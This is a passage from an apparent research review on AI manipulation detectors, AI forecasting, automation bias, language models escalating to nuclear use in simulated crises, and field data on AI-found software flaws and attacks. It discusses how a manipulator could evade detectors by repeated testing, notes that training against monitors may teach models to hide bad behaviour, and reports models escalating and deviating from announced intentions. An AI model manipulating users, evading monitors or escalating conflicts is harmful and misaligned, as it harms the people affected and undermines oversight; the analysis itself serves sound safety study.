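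A second language model then checked the replies from the public policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. The model asked to manipulate was not measurably better at changing beliefs or getting people to sign a petition.

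Explicit manipulation did work better than the goal-only version in two of the other comparisons, strengthening beliefs more often in finance and reversing them more often in health. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less.

The formula's correlation between the detector's score and success seems to be close to zero overall, positive for some tactics and negative for others. A manipulator who rewarded a model for a high total score would get more fear and guilt, which might make the model less persuasive. But the evidence is limited because the researchers told a model to manipulate and did not train it on the judge's scores. The correlations for single tactics may mislead, since a model might turn to guilt only after a person has resisted, and the researchers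 did not correct for the number of comparisons. The conversations were also short, and guilt or fear may work better in a long relationship or on someone who is lonely or ill.

### Using detectors to reduce manipulation

Detectors can warn people directly. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chatbot window and barks when a classifier detects one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics ten times in 28 replies. The control group had no dog, two groups read a briefing beforehand, and two got warnings during the conversation.

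People followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time without help and 53.7% of the time when they got a warning they could dismiss. For example, half of the control group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its rival, compared with 13% of those who got the warning. The other three designs, including one that made people write a reply before continuing, did not produce a statistically reliable reduction.

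The warnings did not make people better at recognising manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a message. The classifier also triggered warnings on some harmless replies, and it disagreed with the researchers' script on about one reply in five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution towards the chatbot, which would also lead people to reject good advice. The warnings still had a protective effect in a controlled test, though the evidence is from one small study.

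Developers can also train models to manipulate less. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers asked a Llama 3.1 model to write propaganda on 250 topics, and a propaganda detector flagged 77% of the results. Three kinds of fine-tuning reduced that to 28%, 14% and 10%. The model might only have learned to avoid the detector, so two people read 50 articles from the most successful version without knowing where they came from. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were.

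The same experiment suggests that inverting the detector might add little. When the researchers simply asked the original model for propaganda, the detector recognised its text as propaganda in most cases. Training the model to produce more could raise that share by at most 23 percentage points.

Benchmarks could also serve as training signals. *DarkBench* (2025) measures six kinds of manipulative behaviour in language models and finds them in models from leading companies. It proposes using the benchmark for fine-tuning but does not test this. A developer who did so would have to measure success with a different test, since the model could learn the benchmark's questions. Safety researchers have a similar concern about monitors of AI systems, because training a model against its monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

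Baldo and colleagues found a way to keep a score useful for longer during training. A language model regularly reads samples of the answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model then applies the penalties to every answer. With these penalties, training lasted longer before quality suffered, and the bad habits no longer spread to most answers. The tests covered counselling and creative writing in general and did not measure manipulation, but they show that detectors can limit the bad habits that other training signals encourage. A manipulator could also use the method. If he trained a model on a persuasion score, the same penalties could stop it from learning tricks that raise the score without persuading people.

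### What a public detector adds to clicks and sales

A company that wants to manipulate its customers can already measure clicks and sales, and a fraudster can count payments. These directly measure what they want, so the correlation problem disappears. Training on such signals can also lead a model to manipulate without anyone intending it or building a detector. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that such tactics can emerge when companies optimise a chatbot for engagement or sales.

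But sales data are noisy. Suppose that 2% of the people who read a message buy something, and a seller wants to know whether a new version would raise this to 2.2%. By a common rule of thumb, he needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² readers for each version, where p is the buying rate and d is the difference he wants to detect, which is about 80,000 readers here. A large online shop can run this test. A fraudster who writes to a few hundred people can't, but a detector would score his messages immediately and for free.

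A manipulation detector would help a seller only if high scores predicted sales, and the DeepMind results give little reason to expect that. A persuasion reward model would serve him much better because it learns from results. Research that measures persuasion may therefore help attackers more than research that detects manipulation, even when both aim to protect the public. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues showed, partly as a warning about persuasive AI, that reward modelling can make a small open model as persuasive as a leading commercial one, and they published their code. Their data is harder to reproduce because it required tens of thousands of conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after.

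The better argument for the risk is that a detector supplies labels that sales data lack. A seller can see which conversations led to a purchase, but not which ones contained subtle flattery. With a detector, he could label thousands of past conversations, find which tactics sold the most, and train a model to use them. This could work even if the detector's overall score were useless, because he would choose the tactics by their sales.

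But a manipulator could get such labels without a specialised detector. AI Watchdog's classifier is Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, given a short definition of each tactic and no extra training. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine open models and found that they agreed with the script between 40% and 92% of the time. Their comparison would save a manipulator some trial and error, but he could repeat it himself. He could also skip the labels and prompt a chatbot to use the tactics. The chatbot in the study was GPT-4o with a brief instruction for each tactic, and each of two human coders found manipulation in 45 of the 51 sampled replies that were supposed to contain it. A specialised detector therefore helps him only to the extent that it outperforms a general model with a good prompt.

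Evasion is a more plausible use. A manipulator who has to get past a filter wants messages that sell and also score low, and he can't predict from sales figures which messages the filter will stop. Detectors miss enough to make this worthwhile. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested how well leading models recognise manipulative text and found that they scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, scoring lowest on tactics that undermine people's autonomy.

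Suppose a detector misses one manipulative message in five. A manipulator who can't test his messages gets 20% of them through. If he can test ten versions of each, and the misses are independent, he finds at least one that passes 89% of the time. If the detector's owner limits him to three tests, this drops to 49%. The misses are probably not independent, because versions of the same message resemble each other, so his real success rates would be lower.

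Limiting how many times a manipulator can test messages against a detector conflicts with protecting users' privacy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open model so that people could eventually run the detector on their own computers and keep their conversations private. A manipulator could then download it too and test as many versions of a message as he liked. A company that runs the detector on its own servers can limit the number of tests, but then it has to read its users' conversations. Regular updates would give people who run the detector themselves some protection, since a message chosen to fool one version may not fool the next, but a manipulator can download the updates too.

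## Experiments with AI forecasts and advice in crisis decisions

AI systems can change people's opinions, but a forecasting tool matters only if it also changes what decision-makers do. Researchers have measured the accuracy of AI forecasts fairly well, but they know much less about how people use them, and most of the evidence on how people use them comes from tasks very unlike a crisis.

### How accurate AI forecasts have become

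The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.09, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

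AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best of them, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

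Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

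Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of them. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026 no forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, a government could have done about as well by reading the public price, which its rivals could also see, so the AI forecast would have added little.

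Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tests AI systems and people on the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see their answers. The ten best bots, combined into a team, scored 1.25 points below the team of professionals on Metaculus's scale, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the humans.

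Live tournaments also avoid a problem with the tests behind many earlier claims that AI could match superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, those tests used questions whose outcomes were already known, and information about the outcome can leak into a model's research.

Even a very good average score does not show that a system would foresee a war. Suppose a government asks about 100 border disputes, and one becomes a war. A forecaster who always answers 0% gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent, but misses the only war. In a real crisis, the opponent also hides its plans and may change them after learning what the other side expects, whereas Tesla has no comparable reason to mislead people who forecast its deliveries.

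### Forecasting with an AI assistant

People may also use an AI system to improve their own forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions. One group could consult an assistant that followed the methods of good forecasters. Another had an assistant that was deliberately overconfident and tended to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

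Both assistants made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate than the control group's. Without one question that had an unusually large effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The trial used much weaker models than those of 2026, so these effect sizes are mainly of historical interest.

The overconfident assistant still improved people's forecasts on average, which is reassuring. But people who benefit from an adviser that is more certain than it should be could learn to trust it. The trial measured only the accuracy of forecasts. Participants made no decisions with something at stake, so the trial could not show whether the added confidence led to added risk.

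### Whether people follow wrong advice

Armed forces already use AI systems to help choose targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly relied on one, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran. Users of such a system can show automation bias, relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, rejecting its advice when they should trust it. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading and shot the plane down.

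In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

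People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, and only deeper training would make them rely on it less.

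The participants were members of the public, so the experiment did not test how people in security roles behave. Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and education. On the easier aircraft, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of tasks, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

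Those percentages include tasks in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions.

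Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of tasks. This figure probably exaggerates distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it. The count covers 2,108 tasks, about as many as the design would produce if those people were included.

The results suggest that military education can reduce over-reliance, but do not prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to military training. Identifying aircraft is also very different from a president's task of judging whether a rival is about to attack. A president can consult other advisers and usually has more than ten seconds, but cannot learn from a set of known correct answers.

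More accurate AI may make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The invented figures below show how these extra errors could offset the benefit of a better adviser.

| | Wrong advice in 100 decisions | Share of wrong advice that people follow | Mistakes caused by the adviser |
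|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker adviser | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Better adviser | 5 | 60% | 3 |

The better adviser might still be worth having, because it would also correct more of people's own mistakes. But the mistakes it caused would be harder to catch, because people would have stopped checking. The aircraft experiments support part of Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about forecasting tools, because some people did follow wrong advice. They did not test the other part, which is that people then take more risks.

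### Whether AI analysis makes officials more cautious

For *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

This study is the best experimental support for Hendrycks and Woodside's hope that forecasting tools could discourage rash decisions. They expected better information to produce that benefit, but the experts may have held back simply because they trusted the AI analysis less. If so, their caution could fade as AI forecasts improve, and it would delay action when the AI was right about a real threat. The study dates from 2022, before most officials had used a chatbot.

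In the same research, the experts considered an accident that killed American troops more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. AI can therefore make experts more cautious when their own side uses it for analysis, but more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon is involved in a fatal accident.

### AI models as leaders in simulated crises

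Other researchers have put language models in the role of decision-makers. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran five models as the governments of imaginary countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model initially escalated in every scenario. The models sometimes escalated suddenly, in a few cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps.

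*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with two rounds of decisions and 21 possible actions. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the differences depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among team members or just asked what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reflect how players' backgrounds or preferences affect their choices.

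*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed simulation of that year. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

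In each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's current choice. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action's level of escalation from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

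At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table below shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alert or threat | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
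| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident after it had already chosen an extreme action. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its median peak escalation level was 175, and it lost every game against another model. With one, the median was 900, and it won 75%. Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, because each deadline was part of a particular story. Still, the change shows that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another.

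These results partly reflect the game's design. Every game had a winner, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. Payne also described one leader to the models as unpredictable, and some scenarios told the attacker the opportunity might not come again. He calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial". His study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the percentages noticeably.

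Payne ran every game in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

### What the models' own forecasts led to

Payne's simulation also tested forecasting, because each model had to predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own. The predictions were good on average, with Claude Sonnet 4 missing by 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000 and Gemini 3 Flash by 149. But some of the worst errors came when a deadline was close and the opponent was losing.

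In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory one turn before the deadline. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. It forecast a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's earlier bluffs might be hiding a real attack, but it forecast only a threat, and the game ended in all-out war.

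These games fit Taleb's criticism that reliable forecasts give people a false sense of security. A long run of correct predictions of restraint left the leading side unprepared for the one time the prediction was wrong. The games also show why a forecast's average error is a poor guide to its value in a crisis, as in the example of the 100 border disputes. However, the same model forecast the opponent's move and acted on the forecast. A human leader might have noticed that the opponent had nothing left to lose.

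### Why simulated leaders say little about advised ones

When an AI model plays a leader, its choices take effect directly, whereas its suggestions as an adviser have to pass through several people, any of whom may reject them. The model would also be given different instructions. If told to act as a ruthless head of state, it produces what such a character might do, but an official would more often ask it to list options or describe the likely consequences of one. A model that escalates when playing a leader might give balanced advice to an official.

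Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may reason about nuclear war without that restraint. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, speed and lack of emotion, often considered strengths of AI, may be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders need to understand their opponent's position and sometimes slow events down. A leader frightened by an AI system's aggressive suggestion could become more careful than without it.

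Simulations are better evidence about what an AI adviser might propose. The change in GPT-5.2 suggests that if an official asks a model what to do about an approaching deadline, the wording of the question could greatly affect the answer. But it would be a mistake to combine Payne's escalation rates with the rate at which cadets follow wrong advice, because the cadets were looking at the shape of a wing, and nobody knows how often they would accept a recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

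### The missing comparison

None of the experiments above varied the accuracy or framing of a forecast and then measured whether people took more risks or attacked first. Schoenegger and colleagues varied the quality of the advice and measured the accuracy of people's forecasts. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice was right and measured whether people changed their answers. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg measured decisions about force, but varied who had analysed the intelligence, not how accurate or confident the analysis was.

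An experiment could put teams of officials through the same simulated crisis. Some teams would receive an accurate forecast of the rival's next moves, some an equally accurate one with its uncertainty left out, some an overconfident and wrong one, and some no forecast. The researchers would record how often each group struck first and how well it had prepared for the forecast to be wrong. To simulate a technology race, they could instead give teams an estimate of how close the rival was to a new technology and record how much testing each team skipped.

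Researchers may so often use models instead of officials because enough officials are hard to recruit. If 20% of teams strike first without a forecast, detecting a rise to 30% would take about 250 teams in each group, or about 1,000 in all, by the rule of thumb used for the seller's messages. Members of the public would be easier to recruit, but the cadets' results show that the public may use advice differently from officials. A smaller study of officials could still detect a very large effect, such as a doubling or tripling of first strikes.

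## Field data on AI-found flaws, patches and attacks

Researchers have much better field data on software security than on forecasting or manipulation, because public databases record most of the flaws that companies announce and many of the attacks that use them. These data became more useful in 2026, when Anthropic gave a powerful flaw-finding model to some software makers but not others, which let researchers compare the two groups.

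### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. According to Mosk, the twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations without naming them. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The programme resembles the early-access option in the game by Landolt and colleagues.

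Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that the work now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

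In open-source software, the search had found far more flaws than had been fixed. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, it turned up 6,202 apparent high or critical flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as genuine and rated 1,094 of those high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects, which had patched only 97 of them, or about 6%. The low share partly reflects timing, because Anthropic published these numbers about six weeks after the launch, and the median fix in one large programme for reporting flaws takes more than three months.

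All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. They also don't show how many of the flaws the partners would have found anyway.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

To estimate what the model added, Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 and linked each one to the firm whose product it affected. His treated group, the firms with access, is the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. None could join, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. They could use Chinese models, but these did much worse than Mythos Preview on tests of cyber skill.

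He used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. Suppose a firm with the model published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 90 afterwards, while a firm without it went from 5 to 6, a rise of 20%. The method assumes that the first firm's count would also have risen by 20% without the model, to 36 a month, so the other 54 are attributed to the model. This assumption can't be tested directly, but Mosk found no reliable difference in growth between the groups in the months before the partners had access. When he pretended that the programme had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

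| Comparison | Estimated rise in published flaws at firms with access |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | about 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with any change since February 2026 counted separately | about 60% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | about 40% |

The main estimate is that a typical firm with access published about 36 more flaws a month, on top of its earlier average of 29. The study included only 13 such firms, so the margin of error for the increase is wide, from roughly 40% to 240%.

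The third estimate considers whether publicly available AI tools explain part of the rise in published flaws. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms also couldn't use. From February on, the firms with access were already publishing about 57% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms. Some of that rise came from Mythos Preview, which several partners were using in March. But some may have come from tools that anyone outside China and Russia could buy, and the restricted programme should not get credit for that part.

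The last estimate is the lowest, and it is only weakly significant. One reason to trust it is that the 26 firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, are more like the treated firms than Chinese router makers are. But Mosk had to end the comparison in May, only two months after the launch, because some of the 26 may have gained access when the programme expanded in June. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in those two months, at about 27% and 68%, and grew later, so the short period may explain much of the gap.

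### Whether the extra flaws were worth finding

Mosk found that high-impact flaws, those that allow the most damage, rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. This matters because finding many trivial flaws would add little protection. Flaws that a stranger can exploit over a network without a password doubled. The model also found flaws other than memory errors, which AI finds most easily because a crash confirms them. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much.

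Two signs suggest that the newly published flaws were new discoveries, not a backlog of old reports that firms cleared before attackers gained similar tools. The median time between a firm reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, whereas old reports would have shown long waits. However, a firm that finds a flaw itself may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready. Credited finds by internal security teams, who had the model, also rose from about 4 a month at the average firm to 32.

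Mosk detected no slowdown in repairs. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors. It records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once the vendor has a fix. The firms with access took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median time Linux distributors took to pass fixes on to their users also stayed at one day.

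This seems to contradict the queue models, in which faster discovery eventually gives repair teams more flaws than they can fix, but Mosk's measures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed or published. His main estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious ones that Anthropic's partners said they had found in about a month. The missing flaws may be waiting in a queue that outsiders can't see, and some may turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

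### Where outside researchers went

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in large firms' software, often for a reward per report. They had no access to Mythos Preview, and after the launch they had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the treated firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected based on researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in any given month.

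Mosk concludes that researchers moved to code that the model had not reached, so firms without access gained some protection too. A simple comparison of the two groups of firms would miss this benefit. But the conclusion also makes the effect on individual researchers sound larger than it is. Those who had concentrated on the firms that got access each found about one flaw fewer every two years, and part of that decline had begun in 2025.

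Although some outside researchers moved elsewhere, external reports to the treated firms roughly tripled, and most came from people with no credits in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have been using public AI tools, but Mosk does not establish who they were. The researchers who moved will have sent more reports to smaller vendors, which may be slower than Microsoft or Google to fix the flaws.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

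A doubling of published flaws could also have led to more attacks. Mosk used two catalogues of exploited flaws to date attacks, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a larger one from the security company VulnCheck.

| Outcome for the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within a month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not reliable) |
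| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not reliable) | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | no estimate | no detectable change |

The falling share is only weak evidence of better security, because attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the treated firms published each month both before and after the launch. If the firms publish 380 flaws a month, that is 1.7%. If they publish two thirds more, it is 1.0%, although nobody is any safer. Flaws that a model finds by reading code are, almost by definition, not ones that a victim discovered during an attack, so many such finds automatically lower the share of zero-days. Mosk points this out and calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

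The number of exploited flaws is the better measure, and it did not change detectably compared with the 26 large firms. Mosk's figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds in the number exploited within three months to a rise of nearly 40%, and they make a doubling unlikely. He did not make this comparison with Chinese firms, because so few Chinese flaws had a recorded attack soon after publication (eight in the main period, compared with 59 at the treated firms). Attackers do exploit Chinese products, but the first evidence appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the treated firms.

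These results suggest that w from the earlier worked example, the chance that attackers turn a published fix into an attack, was low for the extra flaws. This is the best evidence so far against the fear that AI-assisted flaw hunting mainly gives attackers ideas, but it covers only known attacks and about three months per flaw.

However, a public scoring system that predicts the chance of an attack rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. The amount of working attack code, which researchers often publish as a demonstration, rose roughly in line with the number of flaws. Attackers seem to have had more flaws to choose from but used about as many as before. Mosk thinks this is what one would expect if attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, the low rate of attacks depends partly on a shortage of skilled attackers, which AI could reduce.

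The benefit is harder to see than the harm. It depends on r, the chance that attackers would have found the same flaws on their own. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days in their products should eventually fall. It had not fallen by autumn 2026, but before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer. With only about four a month across all the firms, even a large drop would also take time to detect.

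### Attacks across all software

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, covers flaws from all vendors between January 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's analysts saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws published that year. That was still 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds.

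Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and nearly 7 in 2026, so n-days more than doubled and account for somewhat more than half of the total increase. The analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant later found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. This shows that the method exists, but not how common it is.

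The number of zero-days varies a lot from year to year. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026). Eleven a month would make about 130 in a year, above the 2023 peak, but part of the rise came from August, when Google counted 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

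Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers, who tend to point their AI tools at important infrastructure. In one case attackers were using an AI-found flaw within four days of its publication, but Google calls confirmed attacks on such flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

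Not every source shows a rise in attacks. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in late July that CISA's catalogue showed no increase in exploited flaws that year, despite the surge in discoveries. But the catalogue concentrates on flaws that matter to US government networks, and the article appeared before August's jump in zero-days. The article also said that Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws disclosed in Chrome in July.

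The totals depend heavily on the source. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 0.9% of all published flaws within two months, roughly four times Google's 0.23%, probably because VulnCheck's catalogue includes many more reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, whereas Mosk counts any flaw with a known attack on or before the day of publication. It is safer to compare figures from one source over time than figures from different sources.

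Mosk's results and Google's are still compatible. Attacks could have risen outside the 13 firms Mosk studied, and his comparison with other large firms stops at flaws published in May, while Google's data continue until August. Google's analysts had no comparison group, so they can't say how many of the 141 flaws attackers would have used if AI had not sped up discovery.

### How slowly organisations update

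Many organisations are slow to install published fixes. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the 2026 edition, which covers about 13,000 organisations. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched systems, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method.

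AI-assisted discovery in 2026 can't explain this slowdown, because Verizon's data, as CPO Magazine notes, run from November 2024 to October 2025. A better explanation is that repair teams had more to do. CISO Platform, a site for security managers, reports that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to patch, up from 11. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are about four, which suggests that organisations patched about as many flaws as before while the queue grew. That fits the queueing models well, but the calculation is rough, because the percentages describe all the organisations together and the counts describe the median one.

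By the same rough reasoning, if an organisation still fixes about four such flaws while its list grows by two thirds, as the number of exploited flaws did in Google's count, it would fully fix only about 16% of them. It might do better by hiring staff, automating its updates or putting the most dangerous flaws first. But CISO Platform reports that even in strong programmes, 60% to 70% of cases were still open after seven days, by which time attackers may already have a working exploit. Google says that spies linked to China now develop and share exploits faster, which has shortened the time between the announcement of a flaw and widespread attacks.

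### The case about organisations that lag behind

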